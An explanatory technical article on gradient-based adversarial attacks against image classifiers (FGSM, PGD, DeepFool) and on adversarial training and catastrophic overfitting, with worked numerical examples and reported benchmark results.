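# The fast gradient sign method, DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attacks, and their assumption of full access to the input

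## Adversarial examples and the two optimisation problems behind the attacks

An adversarial example is an input to a machine-learning model that someone has changed slightly to make the model get it wrong. The best-known cases are images. In *DeepFool*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) show a photograph that a neural network labels "whale". When they add a barely visible pattern to its pixels, the network labels the result "turtle". This pattern is the perturbation, the difference between the altered input and the original.

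The fast gradient sign method, DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attacks are three methods of computing perturbations that date from 2014 to 2016. All three use the network's gradients, the derivatives that describe how its output changes with a small change in its input. Much of the interest in them comes from security. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) gives the example of malware detection, where an attacker defeats the detector by slightly altering a malicious file so that it stays malicious but is classified as harmless.

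### The classifier, the loss and the gradient

A neural network classifier is a function whose input x is a list of n numbers. For a grey-scale image, these are the brightness values of the pixels on a scale from 0 to 1, so a 28-by-28 picture of a handwritten digit has n = 784. The network computes a score for each class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The label, C(x), is the class with the highest probability, which is also the class with the highest logit because softmax preserves the order.

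Notation differs between the papers. Carlini and Wagner use Z for the logits and F for the probabilities, while *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) uses f for the logits and z for the probabilities.

The loss, J, measures how badly the output fits the correct label y. It is usually cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to y. In the example above, the loss is 0.41 if the first class is correct and 2.41 if the third is. To train a network, developers hold the data fixed, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights θ, and shift the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker instead holds the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the input, written ∇ₓJ(θ, x, y). This gradient has one entry per pixel, which is the rate at which the loss would rise if that pixel alone got brighter.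 Backpropagation, which computes the weight gradients in training, also computes this one efficiently, as *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) points out. The gradient generally changes with x, so the attacker needs all of x to compute it.

A classifier small enough to check by hand makes the two gradients easy to tell apart. Let

f(x) = 3x₁ − 4x₂

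with the label "positive" when f is above zero and "negative" otherwise. At the input x = (0.6, 0.2), f = 1.8 − 0.8 = 1, so the label is positive. The gradient of f with respect to the weights is the input itself, (0.6, 0.2). The gradient with respect to the input is (3, −4), the weights. Because f is linear, that second gradient is the same everywhere. In a deep network it changes from point to point, and the three attacks differ largely in how they cope with that.

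Two classes need only one score, which represents the difference between their logits. Logits of 1 and 0 give the positive class a probability of 0.73 and, if positive is correct, a loss of 0.31. A linear model is a fair example to use. Goodfellow and colleagues criticise the view that adversarial examples are a flaw of deep networks in particular, since linear classifiers are vulnerable to them too.

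### Measuring the size of a change

Write δ for the perturbation, so that the altered input is x + δ. Whether δ is small depends on the norm, the rule that turns a list of changes into a single size. Carlini and Wagner list three that attackers commonly use. L0 is the number of components that changed at all. L2 is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. L∞ (L-infinity, or the max norm) is the largest change to any single component. Here are two ways to brighten a two-pixel image:

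| Perturbation δ | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0.3, 0.4) | 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

In L2 the two are the same size. In L0 the first is smaller, and in L∞ the second is.

The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest perturbation size the attacker may use, and it must be stated with its norm. An L∞ budget of 0.1 on a 784-pixel digit lets every pixel change by up to 0.1, so the perturbation's L2 length can reach 0.1 × √784 = 2.8. The budget also depends on the pixel scale. Pixel values in image files usually run from 0 to 255, so papers often give budgets as fractions such as 8/255, which is about 0.03 on the 0-to-1 scale.

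None of these norms matches human vision very well. Carlini and Wagner acknowledge this and do not choose between them. The choice of norm still affects how robust a model appears. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) warn in *Adversarial Frontiers* that a network that withstands small changes across the whole input may be much weaker against changes to a few components.

### What the attacker wants and what the attacker knows

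A targeted attack aims for one chosen wrong label, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. The two differ greatly on a dataset with many similar classes. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, has separate classes for Siberian huskies and Alaskan malamutes, and *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) notes that an untargeted attack may only swap one for the other. That error is less serious than labelling a dog as an aeroplane.

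Carlini and Wagner call untargeted attacks strictly less powerful than targeted ones and leave them out of their paper. DeepFool works only in the untargeted case, according to the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016). With two classes, as in the small classifier above, there is only one wrong label, so targeted and untargeted attacks are the same.

All three attacks need white-box access, which means that the attacker knows the model's architecture and all its parameters and can therefore compute its gradients. With black-box access, the attacker sees only the model's outputs. Carlini and Wagner defend the white-box assumption as conservative and realistic because earlier researchers had trained a substitute for a black-box model, attacked the substitute, and transferred the adversarial examples to the original. Both terms describe access to the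 model and don't specify how much of the input the attacker has seen or may change.

### Two problems, side by side

An attacker wants to cause a wrong answer with a small change to the input, but smaller changes are less likely to succeed. Cinà and colleagues describe the task as jointly minimising the size of the change and a loss that is lower when the model is wrong. They then group attacks by which of the two the attacker fixes in advance.

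| | Maximum-loss attack | Minimum-distance attack |
|---|---|---|
| Choose δ to | maximise J(θ, x + δ, y) | minimise ‖δ‖ |
| Subject to | ‖δ‖ ≤ ε | C(x + δ) ≠ y |
| On the small classifier | make 3δ₁ − 4δ₂ as low as possible with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε | find the smallest δ with 3δ₁ − 4δ₂ ≤ −1 |
| Attacks | fast gradient sign method | DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner |

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of δ in the norm the attacker chooses. Cinà et al. call the two families "fixed-budget" and "minimum-norm", and in both they require every component of x + δ to lie between 0 and 1, so that the result is a valid image. Goodfellow et al. and Moosavi-Dezfooli et al. omit this condition from their formulas. For a targeted attack with target t, the first problem becomes minimising the loss for t, and the constraint in the second becomes C(x + δ) = t.

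The first problem is the easier of the two. The loss is differentiable, so its gradient gives a direction in which to move, and the budget is simple to enforce. However, the attack may fail, because the highest loss within the budget may still go with the right label. Wiyatno and colleagues argue that raising the loss is still sensible, since a misclassified input by definition has a larger loss. That is true for two classes. With three, loss is still usually a good proxy for error, but a misclassified input can have a lower loss than a correctly classified one. For example, if the first class is correct, probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 give the right label with a loss of 0.92, while 0.45, 0.55 and 0 give the wrong label with a loss of 0.80.

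A solution to the second problem changes the label by definition, but finding one is difficult. Cinà and colleagues explain that the label constraint is not differentiable: the label stays constant as the input changes and then jumps, so gradient descent has no useful gradient to follow. Every practical minimum-distance attack therefore has to replace the constraint with something smoother. DeepFool uses a linear approximation of the network, and Carlini and Wagner use a penalty computed from the logits.

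Papers differ on what counts as changing the label. Scionis and colleagues require a label different from the true one, while Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues require one different from the model's original prediction. The two requirements are equivalent when the model classifies the original input correctly. When it doesn't, the unchanged input already meets the first requirement, and an attack can meet the second by making the model's prediction correct.

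Results from one problem can be used for the other. Suppose that the smallest perturbations that fool a model on five correctly labelled images have sizes 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. An ideal attacker with a budget of 0.3 fools the model on three of the five, so the model's robust accuracy, the share of inputs that it still gets right under attack, is 40%. At a budget of 0.6 it is 20%. The minimum distances therefore give the robust accuracy at every budget. In the other direction, Cinà and colleagues turn fixed-budget attacks into minimum-distance ones by doubling or halving the budget ε until they bracket the smallest value that works, and then narrowing the bracket.

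Real attacks may not find the smallest perturbation that fools the model. If an attack succeeds with a perturbation of size 0.5, the minimum is 0.5 or less, but a failed search doesn't prove that no such perturbation exists, since a better attack might have found one.

Researchers still disagree about which problem to report results for. RobustBench, a widely used ranking of robust models, scores each model at a single budget. Scionis and colleagues object that two models' accuracy curves can cross, so which model ranks higher depends on the chosen ε. When they varied ε from the RobustBench setting on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images, 17 defences moved by at least five places under L2. They are promoting their own replacement ranking, but their objection holds whether or not anyone adopts it.

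Black-box attacks divide in the same way. *BlackboxBench* (2023), a benchmark of such attacks, distinguishes methods that use the model's class scores from methods that use only its final decision. Score-based attackers start from the clean input and search within a fixed budget. Decision-based attackers start from an input the model already misclassifies and move it steadily closer to the clean one, so a fixed budget does not apply.

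### L-BFGS, the first attack, and its cost

Christian Szegedy and co-authors posed the minimum-distance problem, the earlier of the two, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which brought adversarial examples to the attention of deep-learning researchers. Attacks on learned classifiers already existed, and Wiyatno and colleagues mention earlier work on a spam filter. But it was surprising that the best image networks of the time were so easy to fool.

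Szegedy and co-authors wanted the image x′ closest to x in L2 that the network would assign to a chosen wrong class l. Since they could not handle the label constraint directly, they moved it into the objective. In Carlini and Wagner's restatement, the attacker minimises

c · ‖x − x′‖₂² + loss(x′, l)

with every pixel of x′ between 0 and 1. The first term charges for distance, the second for failing to look like class l, and the constant c > 0 sets the exchange rate. For a given c, the minimisation is a job for box-constrained L-BFGS, a standard general-purpose optimiser. It builds up an estimate of the objective's curvature from its most recent gradients, which lets it take better steps than plain gradient descent, and the "box" is the range of permitted pixel values.

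That leaves c. If it is large, distance is expensive, and the solution stays near x and keeps its old label. If it is small, the label changes but the image has moved further than it needed to. The attacker therefore solves the whole problem for one value of c, looks at the label, adjusts c and solves again, closing in on the largest value that still produces class l. (Wiyatno and colleagues describe the search as raising c until an adversarial example appears. That would make sense if c multiplied the loss, but in their formula, as in Carlini and Wagner's, it multiplies the distance.)

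According to Goodfellow and colleagues' summary, the method reliably found adversarial examples, and on some datasets, including ImageNet, the altered images were so close to the originals that people could not see the difference. The same altered image often fooled networks with other architectures or networks trained on different subsets of the data. Szegedy and co-authors also found that training a network on its own adversarial examples could improve it.

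The method was too slow for this last use because each adversarial example required a full optimisation for every value of c, and each optimisation required many gradient computations. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues later timed L-BFGS on a 2015 laptop. It took more than 4 seconds per image on a small network for handwritten digits, compared with 20 milliseconds for the fast gradient sign method and 110 for DeepFool. On a larger network for CIFAR-10, it took more than 50 seconds. They give no L-BFGS times for ImageNet. They were timing a competitor to their own method, but an unfair comparison is unlikely to explain the 200-fold gap between L-BFGS and the fast gradient sign method.

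At 4 seconds an image, generating adversarial examples for the 60,000 training images of MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, would take almost three days. At 20 milliseconds an image, it would take 20 minutes. Training needs many passes over the images, and each pass needs new adversarial examples because the old ones become outdated as the weights change. Goodfellow and colleagues say that the slow optimisation inside the training loop had made adversarial training impractical, and they were willing to give up the search for the closest adversarial example to avoid it.

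## The fast gradient sign method: one step that raises the loss

Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the L-BFGS search with a formula. They fixed an L∞ budget, treated the loss as linear near x, and solved the simplified problem exactly. The attack needs only one gradient, which takes about as much computation as processing one image during training.

### Deriving the step

Write g for the gradient ∇ₓJ(θ, x, y), with entries g₁ to gₙ. For a small perturbation δ,

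J(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ J(θ, x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

The attacker cannot change the first term on the right, so the task is to make the rest as large as possible while no |δᵢ| exceeds ε. An L∞ budget limits each component separately, which means that the attacker can also maximise each product gᵢδᵢ separately. The product is largest when δᵢ has the same sign as gᵢ and the full size ε. Hence

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

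where sign gives +1 for a positive entry, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. Every pixel with a non-zero gradient moves by exactly ε, even if the loss hardly depends on it. If the approximation holds, the loss rises by ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|).

Under an L2 budget the components share a single allowance, and spending it on unimportant pixels is wasteful. The sum is then largest when δ points in the same direction as g, so the best step is the normalised gradient, δ = ε · g / ‖g‖₂. Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, give a formula that covers both cases. The Lp norm is the p-th root of the sum of the p-th powers of the absolute changes, and for any p from 2 upwards the best step is

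δᵢ = ε · sign(gᵢ) · (|gᵢ| / ‖g‖_q)^(q−1), where 1/p + 1/q = 1

At p = 2, q is also 2 and the formula reduces to the normalised gradient. As p grows, q approaches 1 and the exponent approaches 0, leaving only the sign of the gradient.

Goodfellow and colleagues started from L∞ because digital images have limited precision. These images often store 8 bits per pixel and so discard any difference smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range. A classifier should not respond to changes below that precision, however many pixels they affect.

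*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) gives the targeted version as x − ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, t)), where t is the target class, often the one to which the network assigns the lowest probability.

The result may contain pixels darker than black or brighter than white, so the attacker clips it. The rule in Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, converted to the 0-to-1 scale, sets each pixel x′ᵢ of the altered image to

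min{1, xᵢ + ε, max{0, xᵢ − ε, x′ᵢ}}

A pixel at 0.95 that should rise by 0.1 therefore stops at 1. The derivation still holds after clipping, because each pixel moves as far as allowed in the direction that raises the linearised loss.

### The step on the small classifier

Take the classifier f(x) = 3x₁ − 4x₂ at x = (0.6, 0.2), where f = 1 and the correct label is positive. The loss falls as f rises, so its gradient points against the weights. It equals −0.27 × (3, −4) = (−0.81, 1.08), where 0.27 is the probability of the wrong class. The signs are −1 and +1, so δ = (−ε, +ε) and

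f(x + δ) = 3(0.6 − ε) − 4(0.2 + ε) = 1 − 7ε

The label flips once ε reaches 1/7, or about 0.143.

| ε | Altered input | f | Loss | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.6, 0.2) | 1 | 0.31 | positive |
| 0.1 | (0.5, 0.3) | 0.3 | 0.55 | positive |
| 0.2 | (0.4, 0.4) | −0.4 | 0.91 | negative |

With a budget of 0.1, the loss rises but the attack fails. With 0.2, it succeeds but moves each input further than necessary, because the formula always uses the whole budget. The L2 version gives δ = (−0.6ε, 0.8ε), which lowers f by 5ε and flips the label at an L2 length of 0.2.

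No perturbation within the same L∞ budget lowers f by more than 7ε. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that the method is exact for logistic regression, which is the type of classifier used here. The perturbation is also the same for every positive input, whatever its values.

### Why many inputs make small changes dangerous

The 7 in 7ε is the sum of the absolute weights, 3 + 4. With n inputs and a mean absolute weight of m, the shift in f is εmn, so it grows as inputs are added, while the L∞ size of the perturbation stays at ε.

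A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs. Suppose that a linear classifier has a mean absolute weight of 0.01 and that the attacker can change each input by at most 0.007. Changing every input by the full 0.007, in the direction of its weight's sign, shifts the score by 0.007 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 10.5. In a two-class model, that multiplies the odds between the classes by about 36,000.

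If each pixel instead changes by the same amount but with a random sign, most of the contributions cancel. With all weights at magnitude 0.01, the typical shift is εm√n, or about 0.03, which is 388 times smaller than when the signs match those of the weights. A classifier can therefore be almost immune to random noise and still fail completely against a perturbation of the same size matched to its weights.

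Goodfellow and colleagues set ε to 0.007 in their demonstration on GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, because this matched the smallest step in an 8-bit image after the network converts the pixel values. The change was enough to alter the label of a photograph. They also tried adding noise during training as a defence. A network trained on digits with random changes of ±ε still misclassified 86.2% of fast gradient sign examples, and one trained on digits with uniform noise added misclassified 90.4%.

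### What the method did to the networks of 2014

On MNIST with ε = 0.25, the attack caused a softmax classifier with no hidden layers to misclassify 99.9% of the altered digits. A maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions, misclassified 89.4% of them with an average confidence of 97.6%. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.1, a convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15% of the altered images.

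These networks had no defence. The MNIST budget is about eight times the 8/255 now common for colour images. Goodfellow and colleagues justify this budget by noting that MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, so people can still read the altered digits. Their CIFAR-10 budget applies to preprocessed pixel values, so it does not translate directly to the 0-to-1 scale.

The attack was now cheap enough for training. At each step they minimised an equal mixture of two losses, one on the clean image and one on its adversarial version:

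0.5 · J(θ, x, y) + 0.5 · J(θ, x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)), y)

For a linear two-class model, training on the adversarial version alone has a simple interpretation. The attack always costs the correct class ε‖w‖₁ of score, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights, so the model has to be right by at least that margin. (The formula in the paper has the wrong sign for the negative class.)

Adversarial training cut the maxout network's error on fast gradient sign examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. The new network was also larger, with 1,600 units per layer instead of 240, so training may not account for the whole improvement. Its average error on clean digits was 0.78%, compared with 0.94% for the original network. It was still overconfident, with an average confidence of 81.4% in its remaining mistakes. More importantly, the 17.9% was measured with the same one-step attack that supplied the training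 examples, and later experiments showed that this kind of test can be misleading.

### Are networks too linear?

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples arise because deep networks are nearly linear. Before 2014, researchers had speculated that extreme non-linearity was the cause. Developers favour components such as the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs its input or zero, whichever is larger, because nearly linear networks are easier to train. If networks are nearly linear, the argument from dimension applies to them too. Goodfellow and colleagues' main evidence was the success of an attack derived from a linear approximation.

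Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested this directly. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, meaning that its input space divides into regions within which the output is a linear function plus a constant. Their algorithm, ExactLine, finds every point where the straight line between two inputs crosses from one region into another. They applied it to the line from a test image to its fast gradient sign version. The line crossed many regions, whereas it would have stayed in one if the network were linear between the two images.

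They then counted the regions per unit of distance along the attack direction and along random directions. For normally trained networks, the median ratio of the first count to the second was 1.36, and the middle half of the ratios lay between 0.99 and 1.76. The network was therefore usually less linear in the attack direction than in a random one, though in about a quarter of cases it was not.

Crossing many regions matters because their slopes differ. Sotoudeh and Thakur also found that the gradient at the original image differed from the gradients along the line by more than 250% on average. They conclude that the core assumption of the linear explanation is false.

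That is strong evidence that the tangent plane describes the network poorly, but weaker evidence about why the attack works. A gradient that keeps its direction but becomes three and a half times as long also differs by 250%, and the loss would then rise faster than the linear formula predicts. The attack only requires that enough of the gradient's signs stay correct along the step.

Results on ImageNet also show that the linear approximation becomes less accurate as the perturbation grows. When Kurakin and colleagues attacked Inception v3, an image classifier, the smallest perturbation they tried, 2/255, halved its accuracy. Raising it to 32/255 made little further difference. On a linear model, a perturbation sixteen times as large would shift the scores sixteen times as far.

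The argument from dimension still holds for linear models, where it is arithmetic. One gradient at x also still gives a perturbation that fools most undefended networks. The claim that excess linearity causes the weakness is more doubtful. Sotoudeh and Thakur found up to five times fewer linear regions along the same distance in networks trained to resist attacks, so the robust networks were more linear. They leave open whether linearity makes networks robust, robustness makes them linear, or something else produces both.

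### Repeating the step

A single step can overshoot the point where the loss is highest. Suppose the loss along the attack direction is 0.3 + 4s − 20s², where s is the distance moved, and the budget is 0.25. The slope at the start is 4, so the fast gradient sign method moves the full 0.25, and the loss falls from 0.3 to 0.05. An attacker who takes steps of 0.05 and recomputes the slope each time reaches a loss of 0.45, then the maximum of 0.5 at s = 0.1, where the slope is zero and the attacker stops.

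The basic iterative method of Kurakin and colleagues does this in many dimensions. The attacker starts from x, takes a small sign step of size α, clips the result back into the budget and the valid pixel range, computes a new gradient and repeats. On the 0-to-255 scale, they used steps of 1 and ten repetitions for a budget of 8.

Aleksander Madry and co-authors (2017) used a more general form, projected gradient descent (PGD). After each step, the attacker projects the perturbation back into the budget by clipping it under L∞ or rescaling it under L2. According to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), Madry and co-authors noted that the basic iterative method is equivalent to the L∞ version of PGD. Researchers often start PGD from a random point within the budget and add the number of steps to its name, as in PGD-10.

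Kurakin and colleagues' targeted experiments on Inception v3, with the least likely class as the target, show the benefit of repetition most clearly. The table gives the network's accuracy on ImageNet, which was 77 to 78% without an attack. Budgets are on the 0-to-255 scale.

| Training | Attack | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | one step | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
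| Standard | repeated steps | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Adversarial, one step | one step | 73.5% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
| Adversarial, one step | repeated steps | 29.1% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |

A larger budget strengthens the repeated attack but not the single step. Repeating the step helped less when the attack had no target. At ε = 8, the untargeted repeated attack left the standard network with 26.4% accuracy.

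The last two rows show that testing a network only with the one-step attack used in its training can greatly overstate its robustness. At ε = 8, the defended network was almost immune to that attack, but repeated steps reduced its accuracy to 3%. Goodfellow and colleagues' 17.9% came from a different network and dataset, but it may be misleading for the same reason.

Kurakin and colleagues also found that networks trained on fast gradient sign examples could classify them more accurately than clean images, an effect they called label leaking. The attacker uses the true label to compute the gradient, and a one-step perturbation is so predictable that the network can learn to infer the label from it. The effect disappeared when they used repeated steps or left the true label out of the attack.

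Madry and co-authors put the repeated attack into training. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, state the problem as

minimise over θ the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where the average runs over the training data. PGD approximates the inner maximum, and ordinary training then adjusts the weights against the resulting example. Kurakin and colleagues had tried training on iterative examples on ImageNet without any benefit, and suggested that it might take much larger models. PGD training nevertheless became the standard defence. Its drawback is the cost, since ten attack steps require ten extra gradient computations for every batch of images.

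### Catastrophic overfitting

The amount of computation this took led researchers back to single-step training. Eric Wong and co-authors (2020) added a random start by moving the image to a random point within the budget, then computed the gradient there and took the sign step. Training took much less computation, but they also identified a failure now known as catastrophic overfitting, in which robustness to multi-step attacks falls to almost zero partway through training while the network continues to resist the one-step attack.

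Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, tracked one such collapse. He trained a network on CIFAR-10 with plain fast gradient sign examples at ε = 8/255, and its accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch (one pass through the training data). In a repeat run, he saved the weights every 100 batches, and accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11% between two successive saves. Accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80% over the same interval, so a developer who checked only clean images and the training attack would have missed the collapse.

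The overshooting example above suggests how this can happen. If the loss peaks at s = 0.1 and has fallen again by s = 0.25, an attacker who always jumps to 0.25 misses the peak. Training on such examples does not penalize the peak. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) documents an early sign of this distortion. Before the collapse, a few one-step examples lower the loss when they should raise it.

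Teymourian and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a collapsed network that had trained with a fixed budget such as 8/255. Its accuracy on one-step examples was unexpectedly high at 6/255 but dropped sharply at the smaller 2/255. They blame the fixed size and limited variety of the perturbations and call the problem epsilon overfitting. Kurakin and colleagues had reported in 2016 that networks trained at a fixed ε became robust only to that value, and had recommended drawing ε at random, though Teymourian and colleagues describe the problem as previously overlooked.

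Researchers disagree on the underlying cause. Mehouachi and Jabari note that the collapse mostly affects L∞ training, and they attribute it to gradients concentrated in a few pixels. They measure this concentration with (‖g‖₁ / ‖g‖₂)², which equals k if k entries of the gradient have equal size and the rest are zero. The cosine of the angle between the L2 step and the sign step is √((‖g‖₁ / ‖g‖₂)² / n), where n is the number of input values. If the measure is 1% of n, the cosine is only 0.1, and most of the sign step's movement is in pixels that barely affect the loss. In their experiments, training with lower values of p in the Lp norm avoided the collapse but produced less robust networks.

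In this comparison, lower values of p also allow less movement, so some of the stability may come from a weaker attack. The stable L2 run used a budget of 32/255, or about 0.125. On CIFAR-10's 3,072 inputs, an L∞ perturbation of 8/255 can have an L2 length of 1.74, about fourteen times as much.

Other explanations concern what the network has learned. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the perturbation to a backdoor trigger, a pattern that a network has learned to respond to in a fixed way. Kurakin and colleagues suspected something similar in label leaking. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) proposes that the network forgets features shared between classes. A measure of those features drops sharply after the collapse, but the drop could as easily be a result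 of the collapse as its cause.

Pan has the most direct evidence on why training does not repair the damage. He kept a running average of the weights, which stayed robust throughout the collapse, and measured robustness and training loss along a straight line from the average to the current weights. For weights saved after the collapse, robustness fell by 69 to 77% along this line, while the training loss changed by no more than 7.5%. The loss therefore gives the optimiser almost no signal to return to the robust weights. These accounts may be compatible, since a network could drift because nothing in the loss prevents it and end up responding to a trigger.

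In practice, developers can often avoid the problem on the usual datasets. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, trained more than twenty methods under the same conditions and tested them with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. These are some of their CIFAR-10 results:

| Training method | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fast gradient sign | 37.3% | 1,996 s |
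| Random start | 43.1% | 1,902 s |
| GradAlign | 48.0% | 5,612 s |
| LIET | 50.0% | 2,605 s |
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.5% | 7,027 s |

GradAlign penalises differences between the gradients at neighbouring points, which keeps the loss closer to linear but removes most of the saving in time. LIET limits the label information that leaks into training, and comes within half a point of PGD in little more than a third of the time. Pan and Yao, who ran the benchmark, developed LIET with two colleagues, though they have released their code and results. They evaluated the saved network with the best validation score from each run. The 37.3% for plain fast gradient sign training is therefore its robustness before a collapse, and the final network may have almost none.

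Methods that work on CIFAR-10 can fail on other datasets. Teymourian and colleagues tested several on PathMNIST, a set of medical images. N-FGSM, which uses stronger random noise, and AAER, which penalises the loss-lowering examples described above, both scored 1.9% under AutoAttack. Their own method, SORA, scored 35.5%. SORA compares the gradients before and after the attack step, shortens the next step when they differ, and gives each pixel a random step size up to that limit. They also tried other settings for the earlier methods, but found none that worked well on both PathMNIST and the standard datasets. A few methods stayed robust on the harder medical data but needed more time or memory. SORA's advantage was much smaller on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, where it scored 18.6% and AAER scored 17.2%.

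Pan's remedy is to reset the weights to their running average whenever validation robustness drops by more than eight points. A stronger single-step method had collapsed in two of four CIFAR-10 runs without the resets. With them, none of the four runs collapsed, and average accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.45%. Because there were only four runs, Pan calculates that the true rate of collapse could still be as high as 53%. The resets can't prevent collapse in plain fast gradient sign training, because the running average eventually drifts too.

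## DeepFool: stepping to the nearest decision boundary

Unlike the fast gradient sign method, DeepFool doesn't require the attacker to choose a perturbation size in advance. The attacker estimates the distance to the nearest decision boundary, where the model's top two classes tie, and moves the input that far toward it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also meant the method to measure robustness, since the length of the smallest perturbation that changes a label shows how robust the network is at that input.

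### Two classes and a straight boundary

Suppose that a two-class model has the score f(x) = w · x + b, where w · x multiplies each input by its weight and adds up the results. The boundary is the flat surface f = 0. A perturbation r changes the score by w · r. For a given L2 length, the change is largest when r is parallel to w, and it then equals ‖w‖₂ times the length. The shortest route to the boundary therefore meets it at a right angle, and the smallest perturbation is the orthogonal projection of x onto the boundary:

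r = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖₂²

Its length is |f(x)| / ‖w‖₂.

The small classifier f(x) = 3x₁ − 4x₂ has f = 1 at (0.6, 0.2), and ‖w‖₂² is 9 + 16 = 25. DeepFool's step is therefore r = −(3, −4)/25 = (−0.12, 0.16), with length 0.2. The altered input is (0.48, 0.36), where f = 1.44 − 1.44 = 0. DeepFool calculates the step's length from the score and the weights. The L2 version of the fast gradient step goes in the same direction and also reaches the boundary at 0.2, but the attacker has to find that length by trying different budgets.

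### Curved boundaries

A deep network's boundary is not flat, so the attacker replaces f with its tangent approximation at the current point xᵢ and projects onto the boundary of that approximation:

rᵢ = −f(xᵢ) · ∇f(xᵢ) / ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖₂²

The attacker adds rᵢ to xᵢ and checks the label. If the label hasn't changed, the attacker computes a new gradient at the new point and repeats the step. The perturbation is the sum of all the steps. The attacker uses the gradient of the score, not the loss, and doesn't need to know the correct label.

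With one input, the formula becomes x − f(x)/f′(x), which is Newton's method for finding where a function equals zero. With n inputs, the tangent approximation is zero at many points, and the attacker moves to the closest one. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues note that this is an established technique, known as the normal flow method.

Take f(x) = x² − 0.25, starting from x = 1. The label is positive above 0.5, so the boundary is 0.5 away.

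| x | f(x) | Slope | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 2 | −0.375 |
| 0.625 | 0.1406 | 1.25 | −0.1125 |
| 0.5125 | 0.0127 | 1.025 | −0.0123 |
| 0.5002 | 0.0002 | 1.0003 | −0.0002 |

After three steps, x is within 0.0002 of the boundary but has not crossed it. The curve bends upwards, so each tangent lies below it and reaches zero before the curve does. In exact arithmetic, the label would stay positive however many steps DeepFool took.

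Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore multiply the final perturbation by 1.02. After three steps, the total is −0.4998, and multiplying it by 1.02 takes x to 0.4902, where f is about −0.01 and the label is negative. Their printed algorithm checks the label before it applies this factor, so in this example it would never stop if followed literally. The attack in the CleverHans library deals with this by capping the number of iterations, according to its *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*. Longari et al. (2025), in *Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation*, instead apply the factor at every step, which in the example puts the third point at 0.4999, just over the boundary, and shortens the perturbation from 0.5098 to 0.5001.

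Newton's method can also fail to converge. In *SuperDeepFool*, Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023) give conditions under which the two-class version of DeepFool reaches the boundary. Roughly, it does so if a boundary point is nearby and the gradient in that neighbourhood stays well away from zero and doesn't change too quickly. Their exact condition compares a distance with a squared distance, so whether it holds depends on the pixel scale, and it is safer to treat it as qualitative. Convergence was not a practical problem for the networks of 2015, which DeepFool usually fooled in fewer than three iterations.

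### More than two classes

With many classes, the attacker measures the distance to each rival separately. Let a be the original label and Z the logits. For each rival class k, the attacker computes the score gap and the difference between the two gradients:

gapₖ = Zₐ(x) − Zₖ(x)

wₖ = ∇Zₖ(x) − ∇Zₐ(x)

The estimated distance to the boundary with class k is gapₖ / ‖wₖ‖₂. The attacker chooses the class l with the smallest estimated distance and moves the input by gapₗ · wₗ / ‖wₗ‖₂².

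Suppose one rival class has a score gap of 2 and a gradient difference of norm 4, and another has a gap of 1 and a norm of 1. Their distances, gap divided by norm, are 0.5 and 1. The first rival is nearer, even though its score is further behind, because its gap closes four times as fast. The class with the second-highest score is therefore not always the easiest wrong label to reach.

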